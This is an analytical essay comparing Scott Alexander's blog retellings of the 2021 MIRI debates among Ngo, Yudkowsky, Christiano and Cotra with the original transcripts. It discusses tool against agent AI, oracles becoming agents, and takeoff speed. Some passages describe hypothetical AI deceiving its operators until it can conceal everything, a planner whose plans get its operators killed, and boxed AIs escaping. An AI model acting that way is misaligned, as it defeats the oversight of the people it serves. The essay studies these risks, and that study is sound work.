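The variants are more convincing than the story. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the score to adjust the network, but the network need not represent the score or aim to raise it. Training also can't directly reinforce tampering unless the network tampers during training and scores higher as a result. A capable enough network might come up with tampering without having tried it, but only if it already aimed to raise the score. Alexander nearly makes this point when he writes that the trainers have "no idea whatsoever what it's learning", since they would then have no particular reason to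 expect it to learn to aim for a higher count.

A larger problem is that Yudkowsky set this kind of worry aside on 8 September. He had asked Ngo to predict his answer to a question about planning systems. Ngo guessed he would say that training on people's feedback might produce plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would search for whatever makes people press "approve". But even if you "manage to avoid that" and get exactly what you ask for, he said, the system would still choose plans because of where they lead. He said that "the work you're trying to do" is consequentialist, whatever kind of system does it.

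Earlier that day, he had illustrated this with a hypothetical example of a mindless, malfunctioning time machine that prints whatever instructions will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no desires and nobody rewards it, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, its instructions will get them killed. Yudkowsky later admitted that he didn't think most readers had understood the example, which may be a good enough reason to leave it out of a popular retelling.

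Without it, though, readers can easily conclude that Yudkowsky mainly fears an AI's pursuit of reward. Alexander encourages this reading near the end by writing that dangerous future AIs will "probably be some kind of reward-seeking agent". In the transcript, Yudkowsky fears any sufficiently powerful search. The later *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* directly discusses when AI systems show consequentialism.

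By emphasizing reward, Alexander also obscures some of Ngo's evidence. Ngo pointed out that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic, and that it had not first needed reinforcement training in complex environments. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if it had. Alexander tells readers that both men deeply distrust reinforcement learning, but omits that Ngo saw a possible way around it.

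### Was Ngo defending tool AI?

Alexander calls Ngo's side of the argument "in some ways a recapitulation" of Eric Drexler's case for tool AI. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019) that companies could get what they want from AI through many separate services, each built for a bounded task, rather than one general agent. In Alexander's simpler version, a chess engine could keep improving forever without learning to drive, and the really dangerous systems are agents with goals that their makers may not have intended. On this view, someone who wants to cure cancer needs a system that is good at curing cancer, not one with inscrutable goals, so developers should build only tools.

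The strongest objection, as Alexander says, is that somebody else will build an agent anyway, so the tool has to perform a pivotal act. It might design nanomachines that melt GPUs, or answer a question about the best way to stop people from building agents. In favor of tools, Alexander cites the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat the best chess players might also be clever enough to give up chess for philosophy. Programs have since beaten the best players without having that kind of general intelligence.

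Neither Drexler's name nor the phrase "tool AI" comes up in the log, but Alexander had some basis for the comparison. Ngo said on 8 September that existing systems outperformed people at quite a few tasks, even though their search abilities weren't general enough for them even to try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo's written case of 25 September, which he and Yudkowsky published with comments, also opened with a discussion of chess and other games. That document would have supported Alexander's reading better than the log he was retelling.

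The comparison fits less well with the systems Ngo placed most of his hopes on. An AI that understood the world better than people do but was less agentic would not be narrow. His hypothetical planner, which accepts any situation and any goal, would not be narrow either. General planning is all it does, whereas Alexander says that tools have no obvious "general planning capability".

Alexander also equates the debaters' terms with his own, saying that they call tool AI "pattern-matching" and agent AI "searching for high-scoring results". By that definition, a chess engine, his standard example of a tool, would be an agent, since it searches for moves that lead to good positions. The table sorts the systems by the two properties that he conflates.

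| System | Range of subjects | Does it search for high-scoring results? | Alexander's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One | Yes, among chess moves | Tool |
| Visual cortex | One | Little, if at all | Pattern-matching, so tool |
| GPT-3 | Many | No | Tool |
| Ngo's planner | Any | Yes | Tool, as a kind of oracle |
| Human being | Any | Yes | Agent |

Alexander partly notices the difficulty. He writes that a chess engine has parts that plan ahead and goals such as capturing the queen, but that it isn't an agent because it doesn't try to learn new facts about the world. This distinction is sensible, but it separates systems by their breadth, whereas Ngo was asking whether a broad planner could search for plans that work and still not pursue anything itself.

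In the transcript, the idea of a narrow AI is at least as much Yudkowsky's as Ngo's. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone found a workable alignment method, 98% of it would consist of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need. Alexander reports this accurately, but he attributes the idea of a nanomachine-designing tool to "Eric and Richard", when nanomachines were Yudkowsky's example. He never mentions that the task Ngo himself proposed for such an AI was alignment research.

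Alexander also writes that the debate is about whether the "winning streak for tools can continue forever", and that Ngo is hopeful. This is the clearest error in the post. Ngo told Yudkowsky that he thought they agreed about "the limit of advanced capabilities", and that he was talking only about systems able to make plans and do research beyond human ability. He hoped those systems would help solve alignment before more dangerous ones arrived, which requires tools to stay safe only until they have done enough useful work. Alexander's example of a chess engine with a rating of "infinity billion" therefore addresses a claim that Ngo didn't make.

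Alexander simplifies Yudkowsky's reply too. He has Yudkowsky say that modern tool AIs are "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", but Yudkowsky wrote this about GPT-3. He contrasted GPT-3 with MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that people can make stronger by letting it search further ahead. He thought the AI that kills us would probably have a similar setting, which GPT-3 lacks. Alexander's generalization has some basis, since Soares applied the word "shallowness" in his notes to both GPT and AlphaZero, another DeepMind game player.

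Alexander then says that humans progressed from handaxes to theorems because they have a "consequentialist drive to seek coherence". In the transcript, coherence is a product of training rather than a drive, and nothing in the mind has to be seeking it. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself.

### The planner and its quotation

Alexander reproduces the exchange about the hypothetical planner almost in full, from Ngo's second version of the idea to Yudkowsky's remark about "one line of outer shell command". The messages match the log and keep its order. They include Yudkowsky's concession that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, and Soares's interruption on behalf of doubtful readers. This is the best part of the retelling because readers can compare Alexander's explanation with what the debaters wrote.

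Alexander explains that the planner has two apparent safety features. It is in a box, meaning that it only outputs a plan and people decide whether to use it. It also "doesn't realize the universe exists, or something to that effect". If you ask it how to defeat Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, it will reason about that the same way it reasons about world hunger. The example is Alexander's own and makes Ngo's idea much easier to grasp, but his retelling gets one point slightly wrong. Ngo said the planner would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world, not that it would be ignorant of it.

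Alexander strengthens the case against relying on a boxed AI. He argues that people would already have thought of any safe and easy pivotal act, so the AI will suggest something they don't understand, such as a design for nanomachines. The operators must then check that the machines will do only what they asked for. "How good are you at reading nanomachine schematics?" Alexander asks. This difficulty explains why passing an AI's output through humans helps so little, as Yudkowsky had argued.

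Alexander then guesses that Ngo mostly agrees and "isn't banking on this first safety feature too hard". Ngo had let the point drop when Yudkowsky first attacked it. But Soares later raised the difference between describing a plan and carrying it out, and Ngo called this a nice way of phrasing "one point I was trying to make". Alexander's quotation stops at 13:30, so it leaves out this reply, which Ngo wrote at 13:34.

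In the part Alexander quotes, Ngo admits that he is having trouble describing his idea of a mostly harmless plan, and Yudkowsky answers with the joke about the potion. Ngo gave a clearer version, the question about 99% and 1%, eleven minutes after the quotation ends. Yudkowsky answered that too, but readers of the post see only the clumsy version and the joke.

### GPT-∞

To explain the shell command, Alexander invents GPT-∞, which is like GPT-3 but infinitely good at continuing a text. He imagines Ngo giving it a heading that announces a paper which completely solved AI alignment. GPT-∞ should then write the paper. But someone could also ask it to continue an account of what a malevolent superintelligent agent did in our present situation, and it would get every action right. To do that, it must contain an accurate model of such an agent, and Alexander concludes that it could become the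 agent by connecting "that model to its output device".

Yudkowsky had briefly answered a similar proposal on 5 September. He said that some people hoped for a pivotal act "composed entirely of predicting text", but that predicting text about deep reasoning takes fully general abilities and so doesn't avoid the danger. Alexander's thought experiment is more vivid and is meant to prove more.

It has a minor flaw at the start. A perfect predictor writes what is likely to come next, which may not be true. If many kinds of author could have written the heading, the probability of a continuation is

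P(text | heading) = Σ P(author | heading) × P(text | author, heading)

where the sum runs over the possible authors. Cranks, novelists and honest researchers who are mistaken write such headings too, and may do so much more often than people who have solved alignment. GPT-∞ might therefore produce a perfect imitation of a bad paper. Alexander admits that his assumptions are "silly", and this flaw hurts the hopeful plan more than it hurts his objection to it.

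The serious weakness is the step from modeling an agent to being one. A novelist can know what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. GPT-∞ already connects its model of the agent to its output in one sense, since it prints the agent's actions whenever someone asks for that story, but Alexander needs a reason why it would behave like the agent when nobody has asked. His reason is that if the malevolent agent would get more reward in training than the ordinary tool, enough gradient descent could "accidentally complete the circuit". He says he is assuming that the agent would get more, because it could cheat.

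That assumption doesn't hold for the system he has described. In a text predictor's training, the average penalty for giving the real next text a low probability is

average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q)

p stands for the true probabilities of the texts and q for the network's predictions. H(p) is the unpredictability of the texts themselves, which no network can reduce. D(p‖q) measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when they match. GPT-∞ has already reached zero, so becoming a malevolent agent could not improve its score on those texts. An agent could do better only by interfering with the texts or with the computer that scores it, and gradient descent could reinforce this only if the network had begun to do it during training. The formula doesn't rule out a hidden agent that predicts perfectly while waiting for an opportunity, but it gives no reason to expect one.

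Alexander's argument is much stronger for a system that developers train by reward to get results, because acting like an agent may help it get them. Ngo had made much the same point in his written case, where he traced most of the risk to open-ended reinforcement learning. The thought experiment therefore weakens Ngo's position less than Alexander suggests.

The retelling also changes what Yudkowsky meant by the command. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system, and "outer" places it outside the AI. In a comment on Ngo's document, Yudkowsky described the same step as adding "an external switch". Alexander instead imagines that training creates the connection inside the network. Yudkowsky did worry about what training might produce, but as a separate reason for thinking the planner dangerous. This matters because a person could add the switch on purpose, while nobody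 knows how often training would create the connection by accident.

GPT is an odd example, because Yudkowsky said twice in the first session that he didn't expect people to first reach AGI just by enlarging GPT-like systems. On 8 September he added that he suspected other kinds of system would end the world first, though he said he might be wrong.

### The cat and the heroin addict

Alexander puts the discussion of brains after the planner and says it interested him for reasons "totally unrelated to AI". In the transcript, the discussion of brains came first and led to the planner, which Ngo introduced by comparing a planning system with the visual cortex. Alexander's order hides this connection and makes the cat look like a digression.

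Alexander also says that Yudkowsky apparently didn't find the neuroscience very interesting. Yudkowsky said he was rusty on the anatomy, but Ngo proposed trying something else because he himself didn't know enough to continue. The passage Alexander quotes as a sign of Yudkowsky's lack of interest is Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo's question about where a cat's consequentialism is.

After that answer, Ngo suggested that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had produced various local rules, including some that adjust behavior after success or failure and others that search through imagined plans, but he wouldn't call these "levels". Alexander writes that he may have jumped in his chair when he read this. He had long wondered how people decide between their impulses and their considered values.

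His example is a heroin addict who can spend his last dollar on heroin or on food for his child. Heroin's only advantage is that it produces a strong reward in the brain, yet the addict sometimes buys the food. Alexander takes Yudkowsky to imply that these are just two plans, each made stronger or weaker by how much reward it has produced in the past. The addict's choice would then work the same way as a choice between McDonald's and Pizza Hut.

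Alexander calls this answer only "implied", but even that overstates what Yudkowsky said. Yudkowsky seems to have been talking about where the two kinds of rule come from. When Ngo summarized the exchange, Yudkowsky changed the wording so that evolution was "the ultimate source" of consequentialism and reinforcement learning was a "secondary outcome" of it. He didn't say how a brain chooses when a habit and a plan conflict.

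The theory also leaves out most of what Alexander wanted to explain. If past reward decides the choice, heroin should nearly always win. The child can win only if acting on a considered plan has become rewarding enough to compete with heroin, and the theory doesn't explain how that happens. Alexander developed the idea further in a follow-up post on motivated reasoning.

### Arguments missing from the post

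Alexander's retelling of the first log describes what Yudkowsky believes about capable minds, but nobody in it asks how he could know it. Ngo and Yudkowsky's 14 September dispute over utility functions and advance predictions was outside the log Alexander was retelling, but it began in that log. Near the end of the second session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on "one very high-level abstraction", and Soares proposed this as the next topic. Alexander leaves out this exchange and Yudkowsky's argument about apples, oranges and coherence, which is also in the first log.

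It is stranger that Alexander omits theorem-proving, given his interest in tools. Yudkowsky's concession about shallow theorem-provers is the closest thing in the log to an endorsement of tool AI. It also shows that he objected partly because he couldn't think of a sufficiently powerful use for a safe tool.

Alexander also skips an argument about Ngo's suggestion that minds might follow rules as naturally as they pursue outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He explained that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behavior. To use an example that isn't in the transcript, a person told to keep a village supplied with water can respond to a drought or a broken pump as it happens, while someone writing rules for that person has to foresee both. Ngo agreed that this makes consequentialism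 valuable, but said he had meant that a general aim such as obedience might be as natural for an AI as a general aim such as making paperclips.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who joined some of the conversations, added in a comment that people like others to follow rules because rule-followers are easier to trust, and willingly accept less competence from them in return. The session had ended before Yudkowsky fully explained why he thought it would be easier to train an AI to pursue paperclips than to obey. Alexander's readers might well have wanted that explanation, since the story of the chess program doesn't explain why developers couldn't just train an AI to obey.

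Alexander also omits Ngo's proposals for cooperation between governments and AI developers. This omission is easier to defend, because Ngo said that geopolitics wasn't the best use of their time. Still, it leaves readers with only two possibilities, that careful people act decisively or that "some other idiot", in Alexander's words, builds an agent and destroys the world.

### Alexander's verdict

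Alexander says that the argument for tool AI convinced him when he first read it, but that Yudkowsky's counterargument "has unconvinced me". Toward the end, he says he feels convinced that oracles "can accidentally become agent AIs", but couldn't say whether the chance is 50% or 99%.

Ngo could agree that this can happen, but he disagreed about how likely it was at the levels of ability that would matter first. Alexander then says he doesn't know whether a boxed AI could be smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to escape. He presents this as his own doubt, but it is very close to a question Ngo asked on 5 September, about how far above human level a system trained to answer questions could go before it decided to take over the world. Ngo's hopes depended on the answer, and Alexander leaves the question open even though he has sided with Yudkowsky against tool AI.

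Alexander was also struck by how "conceptual (as opposed to probabilistic)" the discussion was. This is mostly right, though Yudkowsky gave a few numbers. He put more than half his probability on scenarios in which AI companies could build prototype self-driving cars, but AI would be able to destroy the world before anyone was allowed to sell them to the mass market. Neither man gave a probability that an oracle would become an agent. On 14 September, Yudkowsky gave his figure for a "miracle" only after saying he probably wouldn't publish such a number if he had one.

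Alexander asked Yudkowsky about the missing probabilities and printed his reply. Yudkowsky said that something that seems 99% likely to work has "maybe a 50% chance" in real life, even if the person judging it is an excellent pessimist with a security mindset. If "some loony optimist" gives it 60%, he said, the real chance is below 1%. The pessimist's odds fall from 99:1 to 1:1, a factor of 99, and the optimist's fall from 3:2 to less than 1:99, a factor of about 150 or more.

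These discounts are severe, but they have to be applied to an initial estimate, and nobody in the log had estimated the chance that Ngo's planner would stay safe. Alexander therefore still had no way to choose between 50% and 99%.

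## What Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI progress, 2013 to 2021

Ngo hoped that AIs would help solve alignment before more dangerous ones appeared, so his plan depended on a gap of some years between useful AI and dangerous AI. Christiano thought there would probably be such a gap. Yudkowsky doubted it, for reasons he had begun to set out long before the MIRI conversations.

### An AI that invests in itself

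In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smarter than any human designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about investment, asking how much intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and how soon.

Yudkowsky borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics. Splitting a uranium atom with a neutron releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Yudkowsky used k to describe three possible futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement makes the next so much harder that AIs soon stop getting better. In "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI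 speeds up growth gradually because k stays slightly above one, as he thought it did in the world economy. In an intelligence explosion, k is far above one and the returns come quickly, because an AI can rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky expected the explosion, and he took much of his evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he saw no sign that each step was much harder than the last. He also pointed out that the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Evolution tends to shift energy to wherever it helps an animal most, so he inferred that extra brain tissue became more valuable to our ancestors as their brains became better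 organized.

Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with Moore's Law. If computers double in speed every 18 months while humans design them, and the designers then run on those computers, the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, so any number of doublings fits within 36 months. He didn't believe the exact figures, but he thought research would speed up a great deal once researchers could improve their own minds.

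The fossil record is reasonable evidence against a fizzle, since brains don't seem to have become drastically harder to improve, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long an AI would take. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might take years, months, days or seconds to get from its first sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, and he called the size of the returns an open problem.

### Why Christiano expected weaker versions first

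Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful, and would already have transformed the economy and warfare by the time the better one arrived. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that Hanson had made some of these arguments before.

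Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, is easier to picture as growth rates. If output grows at a steady rate g, it doubles in n years when

(1 + g)ⁿ = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1

Doubling in 25 years, roughly today's pace, requires growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth at nearly seven times the present rate before growth sped up further.

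That is slow only by the standards of this debate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his position, points out that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano expected growth to accelerate "hyperbolically". In the simplest curve of that kind, output is inversely proportional to the time left before some date T:

output = A / (T − t)

In the last eight years before the formula gives infinite output, output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. This curve meets Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, yet governments would not have long to react, even though real growth would have to depart from the curve before the eight years ended.

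Christiano also claimed that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky later called this "disingenuous". He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have large effects well before superintelligence, but not soon.

Christiano also had to explain the leap from chimpanzees to humans, as Ngo later did. He answered that evolution had selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for being useful. When a process improves one quality, that quality tends to change gradually, while others may change abruptly. For example, a hypothetical company that competes on the accuracy of its translation software will probably improve accuracy a little with each version, but the software's ability to write poetry might appear all at once.

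Developers, by contrast, will select AIs for usefulness at every stage. If general intelligence is very useful, Christiano argued, they will accept a slow, expensive AI to get a weak form of it early. He likewise expected AIs that were mediocre at self-improvement to come before AIs that were great at it. He also thought investors would have reason to act early, because anyone able to raise the money for an AI that could take over the world could have raised half as much six months before, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits.

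Most of the essay goes through possible arguments for a fast takeoff and gives Christiano's reasons for doubting each one. He was partly guessing at what his opponents thought. He admitted in a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, that he didn't feel he really understood their view.

### What Yudkowsky said was wrong with the essay

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay on 14 September 2021, with Yudkowsky first commenting on it alone. He agreed that the criterion distinguished his view from Christiano's. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, without output first doubling within four years.

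Yudkowsky also accepted that weaker AIs would come before the dangerous one, but he denied that they would have a proportionate effect. He thought Christiano kept assuming that something with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or the chimpanzees who had got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

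The Amazon example is weaker than it looks, because one company can take most of a market even when the technology behind it improves smoothly. Christiano's claim was about the whole field of AI. Yudkowsky partly conceded this later in his comments, writing that whole industries do sometimes make money before reaching their greatest achievement.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting the effects of AI to jump. One was generality, which he had illustrated to Ngo with the example of human brains, which first made handaxes and later built nuclear reactors. He argued that because natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must be able to make it capable in many subjects at once. He saw this as a fact about which minds are possible, true whatever evolution was selecting for.

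This is a good answer to Christiano's point about usefulness. If some possible designs would bring sudden gains, developers who want useful AI will still run into them. But it doesn't follow that they will find such a design before weaker systems have changed the economy. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent, at least for systems like GPT-3, follows a path somewhat more like the one Christiano described.

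Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep economic growth ordinary until an AI was capable enough to get around governments altogether. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly matter. Governments restrict housebuilding and immigration, and he expected them to restrict AIs that built houses too.

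If he was right about this, world output is a poor measure of AI progress. AI could improve smoothly and visibly for ten years, and the takeoff would still count as fast under Christiano's criterion because nobody had let the AIs do much.

Yudkowsky also thought that deception would hide the danger. An AI that could conceal only 95% of what its actions meant would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious until it was sure it could conceal everything. Its behavior might then change suddenly, even if its ability to deceive had grown smoothly. This argument assumes an AI whose aims already conflict with its operators', but Christiano thought that was a serious risk at any speed of takeoff.

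Finally, a technology may do almost nothing until someone adds a missing ingredient. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, took most of its ideas from earlier AI, but Yudkowsky said it still broke the trend in computer Go. He concluded that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability.

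Yudkowsky doubted that the answer mattered much for survival. He imagined a language model that persuaded voters to open borders and allow more housing, doubling the world economy over four years before anyone built a dangerous AI. Christiano would then have been right about growth, but Yudkowsky wrote that "EVERYONE STILL DIES".

### From 0.999 to 1.001

Yudkowsky responded to the claim that mediocre self-improvers would come before great ones by returning to the neutron analogy. He said there is a "very huge gap" in behavior between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001.

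Suppose that each improvement to an AI makes k further improvements possible in the next round of research. If k is below one, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

Raising k by 0.002, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a process that stops at a total of 1,000 into one that never stops. This supports Yudkowsky against anyone who thinks that gradual changes in technology must have gradual results.

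But growth at 1.001 is extremely slow at first. The number of improvements per round takes about 693 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.001) to double. By then the AI has made about 1,000 improvements in all, while an AI at 0.999 has made about 500. After about 6,930 rounds, the totals are about a million and just under 1,000, respectively. The gap becomes enormous, but someone watching both AIs would have many rounds to notice it growing.

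How long that is in real time depends on how long a round takes.

| k | Rounds for the pace to double | If a round takes an hour | If a round takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 693 | 29 days | 58 years |
| 1.01 | 70 | 3 days | 6 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 7 hours | 7 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1 hour | 1 month |

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives an example from December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The reaction's k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before the team shut it down. They had time to do so because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction needed those neutrons to keep growing. Yudkowsky calculated that if the immediately released neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction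 would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

In that paper he said he was not arguing by analogy, and he defined an intelligence explosion as having both a large k and quick rounds. His 2021 remark, which mentions only k, refutes the general claim that smooth inputs must produce smooth outputs, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would be fast.

The example is also compatible with Christiano's view. AI research currently depends on experiments and training runs that can take weeks or months. If k rises slowly past one while rounds are still that long, people will see years of gradual acceleration. People would also be making progress during those years, so an AI just above the threshold would at first add little to what they were already doing. Yudkowsky's view requires either that k jump well past one, perhaps because someone finds a missing ingredient or buys far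 more computing power, or that AIs make the rounds much shorter. Either could happen, but the neutron example gives no reason to expect it.

Researchers have since looked for evidence on whether k would exceed one. Forethought concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably.

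### A field with trillions of dollars in it

When Christiano joined the chat that evening, he first objected to Yudkowsky's claims about his record. Yudkowsky had written that people who accepted arguments like these were the kind who were surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano thought any predictions about 2015 to 2020 drawn from Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right, and offered to bet about 2025.

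Christiano himself expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field, and at some point people and AIs together would do AI research twice as fast as before. He asked why AIs would overtake human researchers only once they could double their abilities in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when a doubling took about a year. Yudkowsky rejected the question because he didn't think anyone could measure the speed of AI progress as a whole. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky said that would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

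Christiano and Yudkowsky made more progress when they discussed spending. Christiano argued that AlphaGo succeeded because people had spent little on Go before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took it up, and a newcomer can easily jump ahead in a neglected field. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before takeoff. In a field that size, he thought, somebody would already have tried the easy improvements, so nobody could pull far ahead at the last moment. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

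Yudkowsky said this future sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investors would put in trillions only if AI could earn enormous profits, and that regulators would prevent most of those profits. He considered Bitcoin an exception because it had escaped regulation long enough to grow. Christiano listed factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and data centers as industries that AI could improve, and thought it unlikely that every country would forbid this. But he granted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

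Before they stopped for the night, Yudkowsky made the stronger objection that even in a field with trillions of dollars in it, the important prototype might be somewhere few people were looking. The Wright brothers, for example, succeeded although others were spending far more on improving transport. The next day he developed this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators have to believe in "secrets", things people could know but mostly don't. Yudkowsky read Christiano's view as leaving no room for a secret about AI, since on that view nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

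This is central to Christiano's argument, because large total spending prevents jumps only if enough of it goes to the right place. Christiano had given a partial answer the night before. If a world-ending AI could come out of nowhere, he said, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky could explain their absence by regulation. Christiano said the main thing he had learned from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect sudden fortunes, even though he expected a sudden catastrophe.

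That made it hard to find a bet. They considered betting on Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Christiano thought its value might quickly reach somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He might bet against Christiano's forecast, on "literally anything else but that", but Christiano doubted that they could agree on fair terms. Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies that profit from AI, but Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast.

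Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a bet when they discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, he would take it as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended before that happened, and they stopped for the night without settling anything.

### Cotra looks for the disagreement

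Ajeya Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky on 21 September. The log of their conversation with her is clearer about where the two men differed, largely because of her questions.

Christiano began with Go, where he had thought that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. He recalculated and found it was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in roughly five. After adjustments, he conceded that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule, but he still thought such jumps happened mainly where few people were working. He said AI would develop like computers, airplanes or cars, while Yudkowsky expected something like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well have used the Wright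 Flyer as his example.

Cotra then asked how long an AI would need to "foom", their word for rapid self-improvement to superintelligence, and suggested a range from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because he thought an AI that could do it in two years would come first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier, giving it time to finish before the faster one arrived.

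Christiano guessed that the time an AI needed to foom would halve each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so by his guess an AI that could foom in two years would arrive about 13 years before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky didn't expect a smooth decline. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity straight to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

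Even so, Christiano's most extreme scenario was quick. AI's output would double every year until AI took over the research. The doubling time would then fall to six months, three months and so on, so all the later doublings together would take one year. He thought this scenario unlikely but coherent. It resembles the Moore's Law illustration in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

When they returned to chimpanzees, Christiano now guessed that brain size, or changes that go along with it, explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and people. He estimated the gap at about four standard deviations of human intelligence, which would put a chimpanzee level with a person with an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky called this "pretty blatantly false". He asked why, if size were enough, intelligence had not appeared first in large dinosaurs or in elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours.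 Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between brain cells, and that intelligence might not have helped dinosaurs much. She asked for a calculation of how fast human intelligence should have evolved if size were what mattered, but Yudkowsky didn't have one.

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that humans have better algorithms than dinosaurs, but not yet that there was a major innovation after our ancestors split from the chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky said his model didn't require such an innovation in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuits in that period. He thought that about 95% of what distinguished early humans from dinosaurs was already present in the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. This weakens the example as evidence for a sudden jump, because most of the groundwork would have built up gradually over a very long time,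 though a small addition to it could still have had a very large effect.

Yudkowsky and Christiano again had trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky predicted that AIs would keep getting faster at going from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans, as they had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected this to take years, rather than the decades it had taken in those games. Cotra was surprised that Yudkowsky wouldn't bet on sudden improvement in a set of mathematics problems, or in any of six such tests. He answered that he expected some trends to break but couldn't say which. He and Christiano later recorded different forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

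Christiano thought that larger versions of GPT-3, with minor changes, could become generally intelligent. Yudkowsky expected them to need at least one big change in design. To test this, Christiano listed several possible changes and Yudkowsky called each one large or small. Christiano noticed that, by Yudkowsky's standard, AI researchers were already making more than one big change a year, so he and Yudkowsky both predicted big changes. They differed on whether any single change would help much more than spending more on computing power.

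Spending would be a clearer sign of which of them was right. Christiano estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips and data centers, would cost about $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said that once individual AGI projects passed $50 billion, people should begin to suspect that Christiano was right. He thought spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should, after seeing that much spending, give Christiano's about a 95% chance.

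## The April 2022 retelling of the takeoff debate, compared with its sources

Alexander's second retelling is harder to check than his first because its sources span more than eight years and he tells the whole dispute "as if it all happened at once", as he warned readers of Astral Codex Ten. The post is well over 6,000 words long and reads like a conversation in which Christiano and Yudkowsky take turns, but it quotes almost nothing from the conversation they actually had.

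### Where the quotations come from

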